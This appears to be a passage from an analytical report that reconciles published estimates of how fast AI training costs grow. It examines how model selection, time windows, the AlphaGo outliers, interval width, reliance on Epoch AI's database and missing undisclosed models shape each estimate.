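Over five years, costs would grow about 10-fold at a rate of 1.6 times per year, 80-fold at 2.4, 525-fold at 3.5 and 100,000-fold at 10. The interval around the 2.4 estimate alone spans 32-fold to 205-fold growth.

The choice of cost method explains little of this spread. Cottier and colleagues got almost the same rate from all three methods, and the 2023 report got the same slope for 48 systems whether it used actual chip prices or an average trend. Differences between samples matter more. Acquisition cost grew 2.5 times per year in Cottier and colleagues' data, while their amortized rate and a separate trend in training time implied 2.0, and they attributed the gap to differences between samples.

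### From tenfold to 3.1 times

Lohn and Musser's rate is about three times the 2023 rate for all systems, mostly because they assumed much faster growth in training compute. Both rates equal growth in compute minus growth in price-performance, in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year:

Lohn and Musser: 1.062 − 0.075 = 0.987

Epoch AI's main method: 0.632 − 0.122 = 0.510

Compute accounts for 0.43 of the 0.48 difference, or nine tenths, and the price trends for the rest.

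The estimated growth rate depends on the period it covers. When Sevilla and colleagues refitted the trend to their own data for 2012 to 2017, they got nearly the same doubling time as OpenAI, confirming that growth was fast in those years, though it later slowed.

The choice of models also matters, because Lohn and Musser were interested in the largest systems. In a 2024 study of training compute, Epoch AI checked what analysts would have found using only data up to June 2020. Compute had grown 3.2 times per year among notable models, but 6.9 times per year among those that ranked in the top ten at release. Under Lohn and Musser's middle price assumption, the faster rate implies that costs grew 5.8 times per year, which is about halfway, on a log scale, between the two published cost rates. So roughly half of the gap may come from following the frontier instead of all systems, and the other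 half from extending a trend that ended in 2017. This split is an inference, since nobody has published a version of the CSET projection that changes only one of these two choices.

Both compute rates turned out too high. Growth of 11.5 times per year from GPT-3 would have put GPT-4's training compute at about 14 times Epoch AI's estimate, and growth of 6.9 times per year would have put it at about three times the estimate.

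### From 1.6 to 2.4 times

Rounding accounts for part of this gap. The unrounded 2023 rate for large-scale systems is 0.25 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, or 1.8 times per year, which is 0.13 OOM below the 2024 rate. The two published intervals overlap between 2.0 and 2.5 times per year, but that doesn't show that the rates agree. If the samples were independent, the 90 percent interval for the difference would be about 0.01 to 0.25 OOM, which barely excludes zero. This makes chance a borderline explanation, though the check is rough because the samples share many models.

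Published tests support the view that the rates differ partly because studies use different rules for choosing models. In the 2024 study, selecting models by their distance from the compute trend flattened the cost trend. The older large-scale rule lowered estimated compute growth by 0.16 orders of magnitude per year, slightly more than the gap to be explained. But the compute test covered 2010 to 2024, and its result may not hold for a shorter period.

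Newer models may be the larger cause of the difference. Epoch AI's table of 59 large models includes 43 released by July 2022, when the 2023 report's data ends. A log-linear regression on those 43 models shows costs growing by a factor of 1.8 per year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 2.4. Adding the eight models released between November 2022 and December 2023 raises the rate to 2.4.

All eight models cost more to train than the earlier trend line predicted. The geometric mean of their costs was about $9 million, while the line's value for mid-2023 was about $0.75 million. The group includes GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which OpenAI and Google trained as commercial interest in language models was rising.

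The refit uses the newer cost estimates, but with data ending in July 2022 it still gives the unrounded 2023 rate. This suggests the selection rule mattered less here than the compute test implies. However, the refit is not a published test, and the costs in the table are rounded to one significant figure. A better test would apply both selection rules to the same cost estimates, once with data up to July 2022 and once with data up to the end of 2023.

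### From 2.4 to 3.5 times

Epoch AI hasn't published the calculation behind 3.5, so any explanation of this gap is an inference. The new figure may come from a later start date, a restriction to language models, or newer releases. Fits to the table of 59 models show how much each change could matter. The language column includes models that also handle images or speech.

| Release dates | All models | Language models only |
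|---|---|---|
| September 2016 to December 2023 | 2.4 times (51 models) | 3.1 times (36) |
| September 2016 to July 2025 | 2.7 times (59) | 3.3 times (44) |
| January 2018 to July 2025 | 3.5 times (52) | 4.0 times (42) |
| January 2020 to July 2025 | 4.6 times (38) | 4.0 times (33) |

Newer releases have the smallest effect. Adding the models from 2024 and 2025 raises the rate by 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the column.

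Restricting the sample to language models raises the rate from 2.4 to 3.1 over the same dates, because it removes several early systems that were expensive for their time, including AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo Master and OpenAI Five. From 2020 onward, the same restriction lowers the rate, because most of the models it removes are fairly cheap image models.

Fitting only language models since 2020, as the dashboard does for compute, gives cost growth by a factor of 4.0 per year, with a 90 percent interval of 3.1 to 5.2. This result is compatible with a factor of 3.5, but several other combinations in the table are too.

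The start date affects estimates of how fast the compute used to train language models grows. Fitting a single line to the ten largest language models between June 2017 and May 2024, Epoch AI found that compute grew by a factor of 10 per year. A line with a bend in mid-2020 fitted better, and growth after the bend was a factor of 5.0 per year, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.3. Early language models were small compared with the largest game-playing and image systems, so they grew faster until they caught up. A cost trend that starts before 2020 and includes only language models would mix this catching up with growth at the frontier.

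### The Go systems in the compute data

Including or excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero changes several of these comparisons. Removing them from the cost data up to July 2022 raises estimated growth from 1.8 to 2.1 times per year. Epoch AI's 2024 compute study contains the most detailed published test of their effect. Epoch AI left both models out of the study's preferred trend because most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data, which makes them unusual examples of machine learning.

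An outlier changes a slope most when it lies far from the average date. The compute data run from 2010 to 2024, so the two October 2017 systems are close to the middle. A straight line through the ten largest models at each release rises by a factor of 5.3 per year with or without them. In cost data that begin in 2015 or 2016, they are near the start and flatten the line.

They matter more once the trend's slope can change. Epoch AI tried one version in which the slope changes and another in which the line can also jump to a different level. Both put the break in 2018. The last two columns show compute growth divided by the price-performance trend of 0.14 orders of magnitude per year from the 2024 cost study.

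| Trend after the break | Compute, with Go systems (90% interval) | Compute, without them (90% interval) | Implied cost, with | Implied cost, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bend only | 3.3 times (2.8 to 4.1) | 4.2 times (3.6 to 4.9) | 2.4 times | 3.0 times |
| Bend and jump | 4.4 times (3.7 to 5.3) | 4.8 times (3.8 to 6.0) | 3.2 times | 3.5 times |

If the trend line can bend but not jump, its two segments have to meet at the start of 2018. The Go systems, two very high points just before then, pull the meeting point up, which makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. If the line can also jump, the later segment can start lower, and the Go systems affect it much less.

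In its text, Epoch AI describes the bend-only version as the best fit when the data include the Go systems, and reports recent growth of 3.3 times per year. In its appendix, however, the version with a jump has a better Bayesian information criterion score, 195 against 201. This criterion rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters, and lower scores are better. The jump version also predicts models left out of the fit slightly better. Without the Go systems, the bend-only version scores better, at 202 against 203. The best-scoring versions therefore give recent compute growth of 4.4 times per year with the Go systems and 4.2 without them, so these outliers affect the estimate less than the drop from 4.2 to 3.3 suggests.

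The implied cost growth rates range from 2.4 to 3.5 times per year, the same as the gap between the 2024 study and the current dashboard. The exact match is a coincidence, since the calculation assumes a constant price trend and the compute data end in May 2024. But one data set can produce a difference this large, depending on how the analyst treats two outliers and a break in 2018.

### Short windows and wide intervals

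A study that covers more AI models doesn't necessarily have a narrower 90 percent interval. The table gives the full width of each interval in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year.

| Data | Years covered | Number of models | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 report, all systems | 13 | 124 | 0.12 |
| 2023 report, systems trained on Nvidia GPUs | 13 | 48 | 0.18 |
| 2024 study, ten largest at release | 8 | 41 | 0.18 |
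| 2023 report, large-scale systems | 7 | 25 | 0.18 |
| 2023 report, all systems since September 2015 | 7 | 101 | 0.34 |
| 2023 report, all systems since October 2017 | 5 | 83 | 0.45 |

The 48 Nvidia systems give an interval about half as wide as the 101 systems since September 2015, because they cover almost twice as many years. When release dates are spread evenly over a period, the width is approximately

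width = 11.4 × scatter around the line ÷ (years covered × √number of models)

where the scatter is in orders of magnitude. Halving the number of models makes the interval 1.4 times as wide, while halving the period makes it twice as wide. Cutting a data set in half usually does both, which makes the interval 2.8 times as wide. An analyst who halves the period needs four times as many models to keep the same precision.

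Growth rates estimated over short periods are more sensitive to cost differences between individual models. At 2.4 times per year, costs grow about 1,100-fold in eight years but less than sixfold in two. Costs of large models from the same year often differ by more than sixfold, so a few unusually cheap or expensive models can greatly change a growth rate estimated over two years.

Scatter in the costs also widens the interval around a growth rate. In the 2023 report, the interval for all systems since September 2015 is 2.8 times as wide as the interval for the full period. If release dates were spread roughly evenly before and after that month, the shorter range of dates would account for a factor of 1.6, the smaller sample for 1.1 and greater scatter for the remaining 1.6. The 25 large-scale systems give a narrower interval than the 101 systems from the same years because their costs are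 less scattered.

The compute data have the same problem. Epoch AI's compute estimates for 333 notable models from 2010 to May 2024 gave growth of 4.1 times per year, with an interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For the period since February 2022 alone, growth was 4.4 times per year, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8, which is too wide to show whether growth has recently slowed or accelerated.

Recent growth in training costs can't be estimated precisely. With scatter of 0.8 orders of magnitude, as in the 2024 study, an estimate based on two years of data would need about 640 large models to be as precise as that study's, and its dataset has only 41 from eight years.

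### One database behind most of the estimates

Every rate in the opening table except Lohn and Musser's projection relies at least partly on Epoch AI's database of AI models. Epoch AI created the database for the compute trends paper by Sevilla and colleagues and has expanded it since. The 2023 report used a copy from August 2022, the 2024 study started from a later version, and the automated refit in *Historical Baseline* used a copy from May 2026. Agreement between these estimates is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between estimates based on separately collected data.

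An error about one model would barely change the fitted growth rate. If GPT-4's true cost were ten times the figure in the table of 59 models, correcting it would raise the rate by less than 2 percent. Epoch AI treats GPT-4's compute as uncertain by a factor of about 31 in either direction, but even a large error there can't explain the gap between the published growth rates of 2.4 and 3.5.

Rules that affect many entries are a bigger concern, especially if their effect changes over time. One criterion for including a model is more than 1,000 citations, which new papers have not had time to collect, so the compilers of the data behind the 2023 report chose systems from 2020 onward subjectively. By September 2025, Epoch AI also counted a model as notable if it had cost more than $1 million to develop. Few early models cost that much, so this criterion adds expensive models mainly in later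 years and could steepen a trend fitted to all notable models. It should matter less for the ten largest models, which would usually qualify on other grounds.

Assumptions about utilization could also affect several estimates at once. When developers don't report utilization, Epoch AI estimates it from similar models, typically at 30 to 50 percent for large training runs. If a cost study assumed constant utilization while the true value rose from 30 to 50 percent over eight years, its estimated chip-hours would grow too fast, and correcting them would lower cost growth from 2.4 to about 2.3 times per year. Other studies with the same assumption would be wrong in the same direction, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

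Stanford HAI relies on the database for much of its 2026 AI Index, but warns that the database is manually curated and not a census of AI models. An independent check would need a separate list of frontier models and new estimates of their chip-hours.

### Models without a cost estimate

Developers' secrecy affects compute and cost data differently. When a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, Epoch AI can estimate it from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known, and finds the compute that corresponds to the model's score. It then combines the results across benchmarks with what else it knows about the developer's computing resources.

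Estimating training compute from a curve of benchmark scores against compute works only if the models are about equally efficient. A developer with better data or training methods can reach the same score with less compute, so the curve would overestimate that developer's compute. If the leading developers' advantage grew over time, estimated compute would grow faster than actual compute. Epoch AI reduces this risk by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency. For leading language models from 2024, it fitted the curve only to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

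A cost estimate also requires knowing or guessing which chips the developer used, so many models with inferred compute have no cost estimate. Epoch AI's cost table has no models from Anthropic, none from OpenAI after GPT-4 and none from Google after February 2024. Its only entry from 2025 is Grok 4. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models from that year, including 19 from OpenAI and 12 from Google. Many of these were too small for a table of the largest models, but probably more than one was large enough.

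The estimate probably understates cost growth because some models are missing from the table. Suppose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together released five models in mid-2025 that each cost as much as Grok 4. Adding them would raise estimated growth since 2016 from 2.7 to 3.2 times per year. If they had cost only $50 million each, the estimate would still rise to 2.8.

Adding the missing models from mid-2025 would lower the estimated growth rate only if they cost less than about $30 million on average, the value of the fitted line at that date. xAI's Grok-2 had already cost that much in August 2024. Little evidence suggests that the developers who stopped disclosing details had been scaling up more slowly than others. According to Epoch AI, the compute of the largest models up to May 2024 had grown by a factor of 5.3 per year at OpenAI and 4.9 at Google DeepMind, close to the rate for the frontier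 as a whole.
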